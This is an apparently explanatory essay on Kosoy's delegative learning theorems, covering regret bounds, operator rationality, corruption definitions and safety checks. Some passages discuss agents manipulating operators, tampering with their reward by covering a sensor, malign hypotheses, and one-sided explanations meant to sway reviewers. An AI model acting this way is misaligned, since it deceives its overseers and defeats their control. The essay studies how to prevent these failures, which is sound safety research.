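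The first part of this argument is a proof, but it has to assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the three simple ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. They conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that can't be learned from observation.

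Kosoy's theorem assumes that the operator's most likely action is always optimal. This assumption rules out the third explanation, in which every choice is the worst possible one.

The first two hypotheses remain possible, but they do no harm. If the operator has no preferences, every action is equally good and the agent loses nothing. If the operator wants to do whatever they most often do, the agent should take the operator's most likely action, which is also optimal under the true reward function. Any two hypotheses that predict the same choices agree on the most likely action, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. It may never learn the operator's real reward function, but it doesn't need to. If the hypotheses disagree about what the operator would do in a new situation, the agent can ask.

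This protection holds only while the assumption is true. Suppose the operator always takes a small reward now over a larger one later. The operator may be making a mistake out of impatience, or may place little value on the later reward. Kosoy's condition allows only the second explanation, so an agent with an impatient operator will learn to be impatient too, and asking more questions would only make the agent more certain of that explanation.

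Adding the first explanation to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the two hypotheses predict identical answers but have different best actions. If the wrong action loses 0.4 of the value in either case, the agent's regret is at least 0.2 under one of the two, however often it asks. The same difficulty arises in the pair of environments with one unknown fatal action, but there the operator can resolve it. A designer can therefore add biased operators to the list without losing the guarantee only if the agent can ask, within its regret bound, some question that separates them from every hypothesis with a different best action.

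Calibration could provide such a question. The designer gives the operator a task in which the later reward is clearly worth more and observes whether the operator takes the earlier one. But Ghosal and colleagues point out that their method assumes one can get a person to adopt a known goal. The operator must also be as impatient in the real task as in the calibration task, which the operator's choices in the real task can't confirm.

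## Operators with mistaken beliefs and operators who can be corrupted

A careful, unbiased operator will still choose badly if they are wrong about the world. Kosoy's main theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes this case. It measures the operator's losses in the true environment, so a β-rational operator must in effect know which environment is the true one. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic but argues that it can't simply be dropped.

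### The limit set by prior knowledge

A delivery robot might have three ways to cross a river: a north bridge, a south bridge and a ford downstream. One bridge is sound, and each crossing earns 1. The other is rotten, and the first crossing drops the robot into the river, where it earns 0 forever. The ford is safe but slow, and each crossing earns 0.6. The bridges look identical, and using the ford reveals nothing about which one is sound.

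If nobody knows which bridge is rotten, no policy can guarantee more than 0.6, for the same reason that no algorithm can master the pair of environments with one unknown fatal action. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that even an idealised agent that considers every computable environment has no regret bound.

Kosoy therefore sets the more modest goal that the agent should do at least as well as its designer's knowledge allows. Delegation can pass that knowledge to the agent, because an operator's choices reveal what they believe as well as what they want.

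### Corollary 1: as good as the operator's beliefs

In Corollary 1 of the essay, each possible operator has a reward function and a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment on a countable list. Kosoy merges these environments into a single believed environment. Its prediction after any history is the average of the individual environments' predictions, weighted by each environment's probability given that history. The operator must be β-rational for this believed environment, with β growing faster than t^(2/3) as before. So the operator may be wrong about the world, but must act sensibly on their beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule.

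The agent doesn't know at the start what the operator believes or wants. Its prior gives every possible operator a positive probability and treats each operator's beliefs as calibrated:

P(environment j | operator J) = the probability that operator J gives to environment j

If the agent learns that the operator is 95 per cent sure of the north bridge, it becomes 95 per cent sure too. Under these conditions, a Bayes-optimal agent satisfies, for every operator on the list,

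(best average utility under the operator's beliefs) − (agent's average utility under the same beliefs) → 0

as the horizon grows.

The proof treats the believed environment as if it were the real one. A policy's expected utility in the believed environment equals its average expected utility over the separate environments, so the main theorem applies directly. Calibration ensures that the agent's prior ranks policies exactly as a prior over believed environments would, and the proposition about Bayes-optimal policies then completes the proof. The argument needs a theorem that covers environments with memory, because an average of several Markov decision processes is usually not a Markov decision process. In the bridge example's believed environment, what happens at the north bridge depends on whether the robot has crossed it before.

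The table applies the corollary to three operators with different degrees of confidence. Each row describes a robot that follows the best policy under the operator's beliefs.

| Operator's probability that the north bridge is sound | Robot's route | Average utility under those beliefs | Utility if the north bridge is sound | Utility if it is rotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Ford | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
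| 95% | North bridge | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | North bridge | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

If the north bridge is rotten, the two confident operators send the robot into the river. Further questions wouldn't help, because each answer only makes the agent surer of what the operator believes. The agent has no independent evidence, since it and the operator have seen the same history. Without an operator, a robot that considered both bridges equally likely to be sound would have used the ford and earned 0.6.

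Corollary 1 still holds in this case because it concerns an average over the worlds the operator considers possible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects to such guarantees in general, since an agent may do well on average over many possible universes, but we observe only one.

The value of the average also depends on whether the operator's confidence is justified. Among operators who are 95 per cent sure, the robot earns 0.95 on average if they are right 95 per cent of the time. If they are right only half the time, it earns 0.5, which is less than the ford offers. The corollary's calibration condition concerns only the agent's prior, and the proof does not compare that prior with the operator's actual record. A designer who knows that the operator is overconfident could give the agent a more sceptical prior, but the corollary would no longer apply.

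An operator may also avoid the north bridge because they think it is rotten or because they dislike the noise it makes. As with preferences and mistakes, the agent needs to tell the two explanations apart only if the best route depends on which one is true.

### Corollary 2: when the world can correct the operator

Corollary 2 gives a stronger result if the environments the operator considers possible form a learnable class. The agent's regret then tends to 0 in each of them separately, measured against a policy that knows which environment it is in.

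For example, suppose the rotten bridge has a barrier, so a robot that chooses it turns back and loses only one round. An operator who is 99.9 per cent sure that the wrong bridge is the right one now does little harm. The robot tries that bridge, sees the barrier and uses the other one from then on. It can do this without seeing a reward, because it has already learned from the operator's choices that the operator wants deliveries.

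The proof reuses the argument that Bayes-optimal agents learn, this time dividing the average regret by the probability the operator gives to the true environment. A more confidently wrong operator can therefore delay the guarantee, but can't prevent it unless they give the true environment a probability of 0. Kosoy states the corollary for every environment on the list, but the argument covers only those the operator gives a nonzero probability.

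Neither corollary helps when the operator has never thought of the true environment. Learning theorists call this the nonrealizable case. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, they understand this case much less well in reinforcement learning than in prediction problems.

Corollary 2 also applies to fewer everyday situations than the barrier suggests. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that traps are an especially acute problem when other agents are present, because those agents have memories. A customer who receives a ruined parcel may never order again, and the robot can't return to the state before the mistake.

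### Corruption as an avoidable event

So far, the operator's choices have been evidence of what the operator wants. Those choices can stop being evidence if someone sabotages the channel between the operator and the agent, manipulates the operator, or takes the operator's place. Kosoy counts all of these as corruption. When the agent also sees a reward, the reward can become corrupt too. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) mentions that Kosoy left this application out of her 2019 paper for lack of space.

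The 2017 essay represents corruption as a set of histories. Once a history belongs to the set, so does every continuation of it, so corruption is permanent. The event is avoidable if there is a horizon-dependent policy and a number of rounds D(t) such that:

- the policy's regret tends to 0 as t grows
- D(t) grows faster than t
- the probability of corruption within the first D(t) rounds tends to 0

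Some near-optimal policy must avoid corruption for much longer than the horizon t. Rewards after round D have a share e^(-D/t) of the total weight. If D equalled t, corruption could still affect 37 per cent of the value. With D = t^1.1, the share is 14 per cent at a horizon of a thousand and 2 per cent at a million, and it tends to 0 as the horizon grows.

This definition fits corruption that an agent might cause through its own plans, but not ordinary wear. Suppose the operator's radio link fails by accident with probability q on every round, whatever the agent does. Corruption is then avoidable only if q falls faster than 1/t. If q is fixed at one in 10,000, the link has a 39 per cent chance of failing within 5,000 rounds, and failure becomes almost certain as the horizon grows.

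### How cautious the operator must be

Avoidability alone is not enough, because the operator might cause the corruption when the agent delegates. Kosoy therefore imagines a penalised world. Before corruption, rewards are the true ones. At the moment of corruption, the reward becomes constant at W, the lowest expected utility that any policy could earn from that point on. (The essay's formula actually gives 1 − W, but its explanation and proof both use W.)

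An operator is β-rational if, until corruption, they behave like an incorruptible operator who is β-rational in the penalised world. After corruption they may do anything, including deliberately misleading the agent. In effect, the operator must choose as if the agent would follow the worst possible policy after any corruption.

This allows the proof to reduce the corruptible case to the earlier one in three steps:

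1. In the penalised world, the incorruptible operator meets the original condition. The original theorem therefore provides a horizon-dependent policy whose regret tends to 0 there.
2. Replacing the incorruptible operator with the real one changes no policy's expected utility. The two differ only after corruption, when the reward is constant and nobody's choices affect it.
3. Every policy earns at least as much in the real world as in the penalised one, because what happens after corruption can't be worse than the worst. The policy that escapes corruption earns almost the same in both. The best achievable values in the two worlds therefore converge, and a policy that is near-optimal in the penalised world is near-optimal in the real one.

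For example, suppose the horizon is 1,000, the best real utility is 0.90, and the escaping policy earns 0.89 with a 1 per cent chance of corruption in the first 5,000 rounds. Later rounds carry 0.7 per cent of the weight, so this policy still earns at least 0.873 in the penalised world. An agent within 0.02 of the best penalised utility earns at least 0.853 there and at least as much in the real world, so its real regret is at most 0.047.

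This argument never requires the agent to detect corruption, but it demands much more of the operator. A robot that has crossed the sound bridge a thousand times knows exactly what to do, so cutting its radio link would lose no value. But the operator must judge the cut by the worst possible policy, which would drive the robot over the rotten bridge, and so must treat it as a loss of nearly 1. With a horizon of 1,000 and β = t^0.7, the probability that the operator cuts the link must be below about 10^-54.

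Kosoy writes that this requirement seems "much too strong" in general. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may know enough to recognise it and continue alone. Even an agent that has learned nothing can usually use its prior to do better than the worst policy. She adds that a better definition would distinguish degrees of corruption and let corruption depend on random events that nobody observes.

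### The improved definition

Kosoy published a replacement, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, on 30 November 2017. It starts from what the operator does. For each action, the implied loss is

L*(a) = (1/β) · ln(max α / α(a))

where α(a) is the probability that the operator takes the action and max α is that of their most likely action. The most likely action has an implied loss of 0, and an action that the operator never takes has an infinite one. With β = 1,000, an action that the operator takes half as often as the most likely one has an implied loss of about 0.0007.

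For every policy, the expected discounted sum of implied losses must be at least that of true losses, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

Kosoy's simple example has a set of corrupt states in which the operator behaves arbitrarily, and which can be reached only through an action the operator would never take. Any policy with a positive probability of reaching those states has an infinite expected implied loss, so it meets the condition whatever happens afterwards.

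The condition is met if an action that is certain to corrupt the operator has an implied loss of 1. The loss doesn't need to be infinite, because the true losses after corruption can't add up to more than all the remaining value. An implied loss of 1 makes the action e^(-β) times as likely as the most likely action, which is the same limit as for a trap that destroys everything.

The new definition is more useful for partial corruption. Suppose that after corruption the operator's implied losses may fall short of the true ones by up to δ per round. Kosoy shows that the operator still qualifies if they were reluctant enough beforehand. If the corrupting action happens on round m, the condition is

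Σ e^(-n/t) [L* − (V − Q)] ≥ δ · e^(-(m+1)/t) / (1 − e^(-1/t)), summed over n = 0, …, m

The left side is the operator's excess reluctance up to and including the corrupting action, and the right side is the discounted total of all later shortfalls. At a horizon of 1,000, let δ be 0.0001, or a tenth of a reward per round. If the excess falls entirely on the corrupting action, its implied loss must be about 0.1 above its true loss. With β = 126 and a true loss of 0, the operator may take it about once for every 300,000 times they take their most likely action, which is a strict limit but far less strict than 10^-54.

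For a fixed δ, the required excess grows in proportion to the horizon and reaches about 100 at a horizon of a million. Kosoy's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and at such horizons it is far stronger than needed, since an excess of 1 at the time of corruption would be enough.

The improved definition also makes a separate avoidability condition unnecessary. A policy that always takes the operator's most likely action has a total implied loss of 0, so its true regret must tend to 0 whenever the definition holds. In Kosoy's example, this policy never enters a corrupt state.

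However, Kosoy's first complaint about the old definition applies to the new one too. The condition has to hold for every policy, including one that trusts a corrupted operator completely. It is no weaker when the agent already knows what to do, and the operator must still avoid cutting its link.

### Harms that cost nothing

A commenter on the original essay argued that the definition of an avoidable event is trivial for harms that cause no lasting loss, such as being hit in the face with a brick before round 3. Suppose the agent could dodge the brick, but its policies always lead to a hit on round 2. The commenter took D(t) to be a function that grows more slowly than t, and so chose D = 1. Since the brick never hits anyone by round 1, the event would count as avoidable even though it always happens.

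This misreads the definition, which requires D(t) to grow faster than t. For long horizons, D(t) is far beyond round 2, so a policy that always leads to a hit doesn't make the event avoidable. It is avoidable here only because a different policy dodges the brick.

The commenter was still right to be suspicious of harms that cause no lasting loss, because the theorem guarantees that the agent's regret vanishes but doesn't rule out corruption. The policy constructed in the proof treats corruption as a disaster, but a Bayes-optimal agent plans with the true rewards, so it may manipulate an operator it no longer needs if the operator's reward function assigns almost no loss to being manipulated. Kosoy's claim that the approach can in principle avoid manipulation therefore holds only where manipulation loses a lasting share of the value.

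Corollary 1 uses the essay's general definition of β-rationality, so it also covers an operator who is both mistaken and corruptible. Such an operator may be wrong about facts of the environment, such as whether a software update will cut the radio link, but not about what would corrupt them. An operator who doesn't notice that flattering reports sway their judgement will readily choose actions that produce such reports. The implied loss of those actions is then close to 0, and neither definition of corruption covers that operator.

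## When the agent sees the reward: guarantees with an operator who is only safe

The theorems about β-rational operators don't cover a cautious operator who usually does something harmless and only occasionally finds the best action. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proved that such an operator is good enough if the agent can observe its reward. The agent can then work out for itself which harmless action gives the most reward, and it needs the operator mainly to find out which actions are harmless. Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning and published a revised theorem and algorithm for it in 2019.

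### What the agent gains and what it gives up

The agent acts or delegates as before, but it now also sees the reward on every round, including delegated ones. The environment must now be a finite Markov decision process. It has finitely many states and actions, each state has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and the probability of each next state (the transition probability) depends only on the current state and action. The theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent can't see the reward, also covers environments in which the entire history matters.

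In the 2019 theorem, all the hypotheses share the same states, actions and rewards. They differ only in the transition probabilities and in how the operator chooses. The theorem still covers unknown payoffs. For example, a slot machine can have a "paid" state with reward 1 and an "unpaid" state with reward 0, where the agent doesn't know how likely each lever is to lead to "paid".

In a finite Markov decision process, the same actions stay optimal at every horizon beyond some length, and the theorem relies on this. Theorists call these actions Blackwell optimal. Suppose an agent can stay where it earns a reward of 0.9 per round, or travel for ten rounds without reward to a place where it earns 1 per round. With horizon t, travelling is better if e^(-10/t) is above 0.9, which is true whenever t is above 95. Kosoy can therefore define a good operator without mentioning the horizon, though the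 guarantee applies only once the horizon is long enough that the optimal actions no longer change.

### The sane operator

Kosoy calls an operator ε-sane if they meet two conditions in every state:

- **Safety:** the operator never takes an action that loses long-run value.
- **Competence:** the operator takes some Blackwell-optimal action with a probability above ε.

The safety condition concerns the loss V − Q as the horizon grows without limit. A detour that wastes a thousand rewards is acceptable, because that loss shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. An action with a 1 per cent risk of permanent ruin is not acceptable if some other action avoids the risk. If ruin is unavoidable, no action counts as a trap. Kosoy has suggested the heat death of the universe as a possible example of unavoidable ruin.

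The table compares four operators in the environment with one fatal, one idle and one rewarding action, at a horizon of 1,000.

| Operator | Fatal | Idle | Rewarding | Largest β | Sane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and usually right | 0% | 12% | 88% | about 2,000 | Yes, for ε below 0.88 |
| Careful and indifferent | 0% | 50% | 50% | none | Yes, for ε below 0.5 |
| Careful and usually idle | 0% | 90% | 10% | none | Yes, for ε below 0.1 |
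| Usually right, with one fatal slip in a million | 0.0001% | 12% | 88% | about 14 | No |

In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy presents sanity as a weaker requirement than β-rationality. It is much weaker for harmless mistakes, since a sane operator may prefer a wrong action nine times out of ten. But it is stricter for fatal mistakes, which a β-rational operator may make with a tiny probability and a sane operator must never make.

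For regret to vanish, fatal errors must become rarer as the horizon lengthens. An operator who never makes them meets this requirement at every horizon, so the growth condition on β disappears and the same operator can serve for all long horizons.

The October 2017 essay has a slightly weaker competence condition. The operator need only take a nearly optimal action with probability above ε. An action is nearly optimal if taking it on every round would lose no more than a fixed number of rewards over the horizon.

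### How the agent chooses

Kosoy's algorithm builds on posterior sampling, a standard method of exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. If a hypothesis has a probability of 20 per cent, the agent acts on it about a fifth of the time until new evidence changes that probability.

On its own, this method is dangerous where there are traps. In the discussion under Kosoy's 2018 research agenda, a commenter imagined an agent that gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial. Each time it picked a hypothesis, it would have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. Kosoy's algorithm therefore adds a safety check.

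The agent begins by giving each of its N hypotheses a probability of 1/N. It then works in intervals of T rounds:

1. At the start of an interval, pick a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
2. On each round, find the action that this hypothesis's optimal policy takes in the current state.
3. Check whether, under every surviving hypothesis, the operator has a positive probability of taking that action in this state. If so, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
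4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, on a delegated round, the operator's choice.
5. Set to 0 any probability below a cut-off η, and rescale the rest.
6. If the picked hypothesis has itself dropped out, spend the remaining rounds of the interval on any action that passes the check in step 3, or delegate if there is none.

The agent checks an action using only its hypotheses about the operator, without contacting the operator. As long as the agent hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis, any action that passes is one the real operator might take. A sane operator never takes a fatal action, so an action that passes can't be fatal.

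An answer in one state can rule out every hypothesis under which some action in a different state is fatal, and the agent may then take that action without having seen the operator take it. Byrnes first describes the agent as basically restricting itself to actions it has seen the operator take, but then adds a correction from Kosoy.

Suppose one of three actions is fatal, one is idle and one is rewarding, which gives six hypotheses about which is which. The operator takes the idle action 90 per cent of the time and the rewarding one 10 per cent. At first, any action might be fatal, so the agent delegates. If the operator takes action 1 and no reward follows, action 1 must be the idle one. The agent still can't tell which of the other two is fatal, and it learns nothing more when the operator repeats the idle action, so it has to keep delegating. Once the operator takes the rewarding action,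 the agent sees the reward and, from the next interval at the latest, takes that action itself.

The agent needs ten questions on average, whatever the horizon. It loses nine rewards by asking them, and step 6 may make it waste parts of two intervals on the idle action.

The check stops protecting the agent if step 5 removes the true hypothesis. By the same argument as in the inverse setting, the risk is at most (N − 1)η. With six hypotheses, a horizon of a million and η = t^(-1/4), this bound is 16 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the five-step rule in the inverse setting. In the three-action example the actual risk is zero, because the evidence either eliminates a hypothesis completely or leaves it as likely as the other survivors.

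### The four sources of loss

Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the operator in every hypothesis is ε-sane. Written with 1/t in place of 1 − γ, it bounds the regret averaged over the hypotheses:

average regret ≤ C · [ηN + τ/T + √(T ln N / (ηt)) + (T ln N / (η²t)) · (1/ε + |A|)]

C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate, and |A| is the number of actions. The mixing term τ is roughly how many full rewards the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses.

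| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent drops the true hypothesis |
| τ/T | An interval ends in a worse state than an optimal policy would have reached |
| √(T ln N / (ηt)) | The agent follows a policy that is optimal only under a false hypothesis |
| (T ln N / (η²t)) · (1/ε + \|A\|) | The agent delegates, and the operator may choose badly |

The τ/T term comes from counting intervals. About t/T intervals fit within the horizon, and each can leave the agent up to about τ rewards behind, for a total of tτ/T rewards, or a share of τ/T.

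The square root comes from an entropy budget like the one in the inverse setting. If following a false hypothesis earns less than following the true one would, the shortfall is evidence about which hypothesis is true. The information gained is at least proportional to the square of the shortfall, and the agent can learn at most ln N in total, so large shortfalls can't continue for long.

The last term is the most pessimistic. The expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε), and the proof treats each interval that contains a delegation as a complete loss, which removes T/t of the value. The proof also compares the agent with one that has picked the true hypothesis for the interval. The agent picks it with probability at least η, which introduces a further factor of 1/η.

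Longer intervals T reduce the loss from switching policies but increase the loss counted for each question in this calculation. A lower cut-off η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis but allows more questions. Kosoy lets η fall like t^(-1/4) and T grow like t^(1/4), so all four terms shrink at the same rate, t^(-1/4).

### How long the horizon must be

Corollary 1 gives the resulting bound for every hypothesis separately:

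regret < C · Ξ · t^(-1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4)

In the scaling that online learning uses, the total loss is of order t^(3/4). The number of delegations is of order t^(1/4), except with probability of order t^(-1/4).

With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 9, Ξ is about 130. If C were 1, the bound would be useless below a horizon of about 300 million rounds, and would be 0.74 at a billion rounds and 0.13 at 10^12. The true value of C could change these horizons greatly, since doubling C multiplies the horizon needed for a given bound by 16.

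Kosoy's October 2017 theorem gave only the rate. She later published a more precise version that gives the explicit dependence on the number of hypotheses, the operator's competence and the mixing term, and the 2019 formula has the same form. The next table shows how the required horizon depends on these quantities, again with C set to 1.

| Change to the example | Ξ | Bound falls below 1 from |
|---|---|---|
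| None | 132 | 300 million rounds |
| 20 hypotheses instead of 10 | 397 | 25 billion |
| ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 221 | 2.4 billion |
| τ = 99 instead of 9 | 234 | 3 billion |

The required horizon is less sensitive to the operator's competence than to the number of hypotheses, N. If the operator finds the best action a tenth as often, the horizon must be eight times longer, whereas doubling N makes it 83 times longer. Part of the dependence on N arises because turning a bound on average regret into a bound for each hypothesis multiplies it by N.

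The more precise version also relates τ to how quickly the environment settles under an optimal policy. Suppose that after n rounds the state probabilities differ from their long-run pattern by at most Fλ^n, and that this pattern has a period of at most P rounds. Then τ is at most F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P. With F = 1, λ = 0.8 and P = 1, this bound is 10. If the environment settles more slowly, with λ = 0.98, the bound rises to 100.

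### Why fewer questions suffice

In the inverse setting, the number of questions can grow like t^(2/3) because the agent may have to detect a slight preference. The information in each answer shrinks with the square of the strength of that preference.

The 2019 agent checks whether the operator might take an action, rather than whether the operator prefers it. It delegates only if the operator would take the proposed action with probability above ε under the picked hypothesis but would never take it under some other surviving hypothesis. If the operator does take the action, the probability of every hypothesis that ruled it out immediately drops to zero. If the picked hypothesis has been eliminated and no action passes the check, whatever the operator does will also contradict some surviving hypothesis.

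Because each surviving hypothesis has a probability of at least η, Kosoy can show that the expected information per answer is at least

η · ln[1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)]

For ε = 0.1, this minimum is about 0.038η. It is proportional to η rather than η², and η shrinks only like t^(-1/4). Dividing the initial entropy ln N by the minimum gives a cap on the expected number of questions. The table compares this cap with the earlier one for six hypotheses and three actions, using ε = 0.1 and η = t^(-1/4).

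| Horizon t | Cap when the agent can't see the reward | Cap when it can |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 3.2 million | 1,500 |
| 10^9 | 323 million | 8,400 |
| 10^12 | 32 billion | 47,000 |

Both caps apply to the imaginary run, in which a signal prevents the agent from dropping the truth.

Although the agent asks fewer questions, its regret bound of t^(3/4) is weaker than t^(2/3), but it holds even if the operator is right only one time in ten. Kosoy does not prove a matching lower bound. The analysis counts every interval with a question as a complete loss, which suggests that a finer analysis could improve the rate.

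Even a few questions can demand a lot of the operator, who must be ready to take over on any round. Kosoy acknowledges in her research agenda that this is unrealistic for a machine that acts quickly. Treating ten rounds as one long action would give the operator more time, but she notes that it adds an exponential penalty to the bound. With three actions per round, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten. An operator who has a 10 per cent chance of picking the best action each round, independently of the other rounds, gets all ten right on average once in ten billion attempts.

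### Rewards that stop being reliable

An agent that sees its reward may be able to tamper with it. A cleaning robot, for example, might get a reward of 1 in every round by covering its dirt sensor. Kosoy's October essay deals with this by allowing corrupt states, in which neither the reward nor the operator is reliable.

In every uncorrupt state, the operator must meet the conditions for sanity and have no chance of causing corruption. Some nearly optimal action must avoid corruption with certainty. Two hypotheses may disagree about which states are corrupt and what the rewards are there, but they must agree on the reward in any situation that both treat as uncorrupt. The agent then plans as if every corrupt state were inescapable and had a reward of 0. Covering the sensor becomes a trap under the true hypothesis, and the regret bound keeps the same rate.

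The theorem is meant for environments with traps, and it does cover them. Michael Cohen objected in a comment on the essay that the result seems to apply only to ergodic environments, where an agent can get from any state to any other, because a step in the proof discards all states unreachable from the start. That step keeps traps, since the agent can reach them from the start even though it can't get back. In the three-action example, the step discards nothing, and the environment is not ergodic.

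### Can a person be sane about a machine's plans?

An operator must be sane in every state, including states no person would have reached alone. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this assumption in the discussion under Kosoy's 2018 research agenda. She argued that to avoid catastrophes, an operator would need to understand much of the machine's decision-making, including its model of the world. She asked whether Kosoy was assuming a high degree of transparency.

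Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. A person's next action depends on their unfinished reasoning as well as on what they have observed. Even if the machine behaved exactly as the operator would, its reasoning would be hidden, and an operator who suddenly took over couldn't continue the plan. She suggested that the operator keep a "diary" of their reasoning, which the theory would treat as part of the environment. A machine that imitates the operator's safe behaviour would have to keep the diary too.

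Taylor replied that the machine might also change the world in ways the operator doesn't understand. If it is partway through building a nuclear reactor, an operator who knows nothing about reactors can't be relied on to act sanely. The machine could write its reactor plan in the diary first, but she considered this essentially the same as transparency. Kosoy agreed, but found the approach attractive because designers wouldn't need a separate technique to make the machine transparent. The operator wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the machine wouldn't either.

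The diary fits the 2019 algorithm because a state can include the diary's contents. The operator would never start the reactor when the diary is empty, so the action fails the check. Once the diary contains a good explanation, the operator might start it, and the action can pass. However, this only moves the safety condition to the explanations, since the operator must never accept a convincing explanation of a fatal plan. Kosoy also has to assume that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world, and she said the idea still required a formal analysis.

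The dispute resumed in 2019, after Rohin Shah summarised Kosoy's paper in *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter. Shah thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and was much more worried about one that deliberately works against people.

Kosoy answered that most deliberate harm can also be seen as ignorance. Her example was a malign hypothesis that predicts correctly for a long time and then makes a false prediction that would lead the agent into a catastrophe. At that point the hypotheses disagree about what is safe, so the agent delegates, and the operator's choice is evidence against the malign hypothesis. This defence works only if the true hypothesis is still above the cut-off. Kosoy concedes in her research agenda that such an attack might succeed if the malign hypothesis became overwhelmingly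 more likely than the true one.

Shah then described a case in which a machine that maximises paperclips has built a complicated gadget, and the operator doesn't realise that it is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the operator wouldn't do anything strange and complicated that they didn't understand, so the machine couldn't either. The diary would keep this from being too restrictive. It would also offer some protection against manipulation, because the machine could write only explanations that the operator might have produced. She admitted that this protection was insufficient, since the machine could list every argument for a plan and none against it. She hoped to strengthen it with ideas from debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Shah thought this direction seemed good.

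Kosoy's reply is convincing for an operator who refuses when confused, but it doesn't help with one who mistakes the nanorobot for an ordinary paperclip machine and switches it on. That operator violates the safety condition, so the theorem doesn't apply.

An operator who rejects everything unfamiliar may satisfy the safety condition but fail the competence condition if the best plan is beyond their understanding. The agent could still avoid traps by keeping to actions the operator might take, but the regret bound would no longer hold, because it compares the agent with a plan the operator would never begin.

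Shah also asked whether the approach is any safer than having a person review all of the machine's actions, or whether it only makes that review less work. Kosoy said the current version more or less only makes review less work, provided the reviewer is conservative. She was aiming for a softer version that would limit how far the machine's policy may depart from the operator's, instead of dividing actions into permitted and forbidden.

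## Catastrophes the operator cannot avert, and losses that arrive late

A sane operator never takes an action that loses long-run value. This requirement is reasonable when wrong actions are the only danger, but very strong when disaster can happen while the operator delays.

Suppose a dam has a one in 1,000 chance of bursting each round until someone repairs it, which takes one round. Each round earns 1 while the dam stands and 0 after it bursts. Waiting one round lowers the expected utility by about 0.001 at every horizon, because it adds a one in 1,000 chance of losing all future rewards. A sane operator must therefore repair the dam immediately, but may waste many rounds in a safe place, where each wasted round loses only about 1/t.

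### An operator who would not need the agent

The same problem affects the operators that Kosoy calls locally sane. As long as the state is uncorrupted, meaning that the reward and the operator's own choices are still reliable, such an operator is sane and never risks causing corruption.

This definition allows things to go wrong, but only through actions that the operator would never take. If the dam needs ten repair steps in the right order, a locally sane operator must take all ten without a pause. Such an operator would avert the catastrophe as well as anyone could, so the agent would have nothing to add. Kosoy admits that the assumption is unrealistic for people and makes the theory unsuitable for her ultimate interest, studying how AI could avert catastrophes. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, she says she has in mind an AI system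 that blocks other, dangerous AI systems, which its operator could not do alone.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with its operator, as Plaut and colleagues do, but then a disaster that the operator would also have suffered doesn't count against the agent.

### Letting the operator leak value

In a follow-up to the October essay, Kosoy fixes the problem by dividing the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. In the dangerous states, the operator may now lose some long-run value.

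The definition compares the real world with a gentler imaginary one where the dam never bursts, so a delay loses only the rewards missed during it. In a dangerous state, the real world behaves like the gentler one with probability 1 − δ on each round, and with probability δ anything can happen. Likewise, with probability 1 − δ the operator chooses as a good operator would in the gentler world, and with probability δ they may do anything. The number δ, called the leakage, has to cover both the rate of disasters and the rate of the operator's mistakes.

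Apart from this leakage, the operator must avoid corruption, never give up the chance of reaching safety, and take the optimal policy's next step with probability above ε. In safe states, no leakage is allowed and the operator must be fully sane.

Let m be the expected number of rounds that the optimal policy needs to reach safety in the gentler world. For a fixed list of hypotheses and a fixed ε, Kosoy proves that

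regret = O( max(δt, 1) · (m/t)^(1/4) + mδ )

In the most interesting case, disasters would strike many times per horizon, so δt is large, and averting them takes much less time than a horizon. The bound then simplifies to δ · m^(1/4) · t^(3/4).

The simplified formula comes from counting dangerous rounds. Kosoy's proof replaces each hypothesis with two imaginary versions. In one, a signal appears when the agent reaches safety, and every round from then on earns a full reward, while a dangerous round earns at most half. In the other, there is no signal and the agent earns half its usual reward. The two look the same until the agent reaches safety, so a policy that does well in both must reach safety quickly without sacrificing much of the real reward.

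The earlier theorem for sane operators applies to these imaginary worlds and limits the total loss to the order of m^(1/4) · t^(3/4) rewards. Each dangerous round in the first version loses at least half a reward, so the number of extra dangerous rounds is at most of the same order. Each carries a probability δ of disaster, so multiplying their number by δ gives the bound.

The regret tends to 0 if m/t tends to 0 and δ falls faster than m^(-1/4) · t^(-3/4). If δ also falls more slowly than 1/t, disaster is almost certain within the horizon if nobody acts, but the agent almost always averts it. The table shows such a case, with m = 16, δ = t^(-0.9) and the unknown constant in the bound set to 1.

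| Horizon t | Chance of disaster per dangerous round | Utility if nobody acts | Bound on the agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 1 in 16 million | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 10^12 | 1 in 63 billion | 0.06 | 0.03 |
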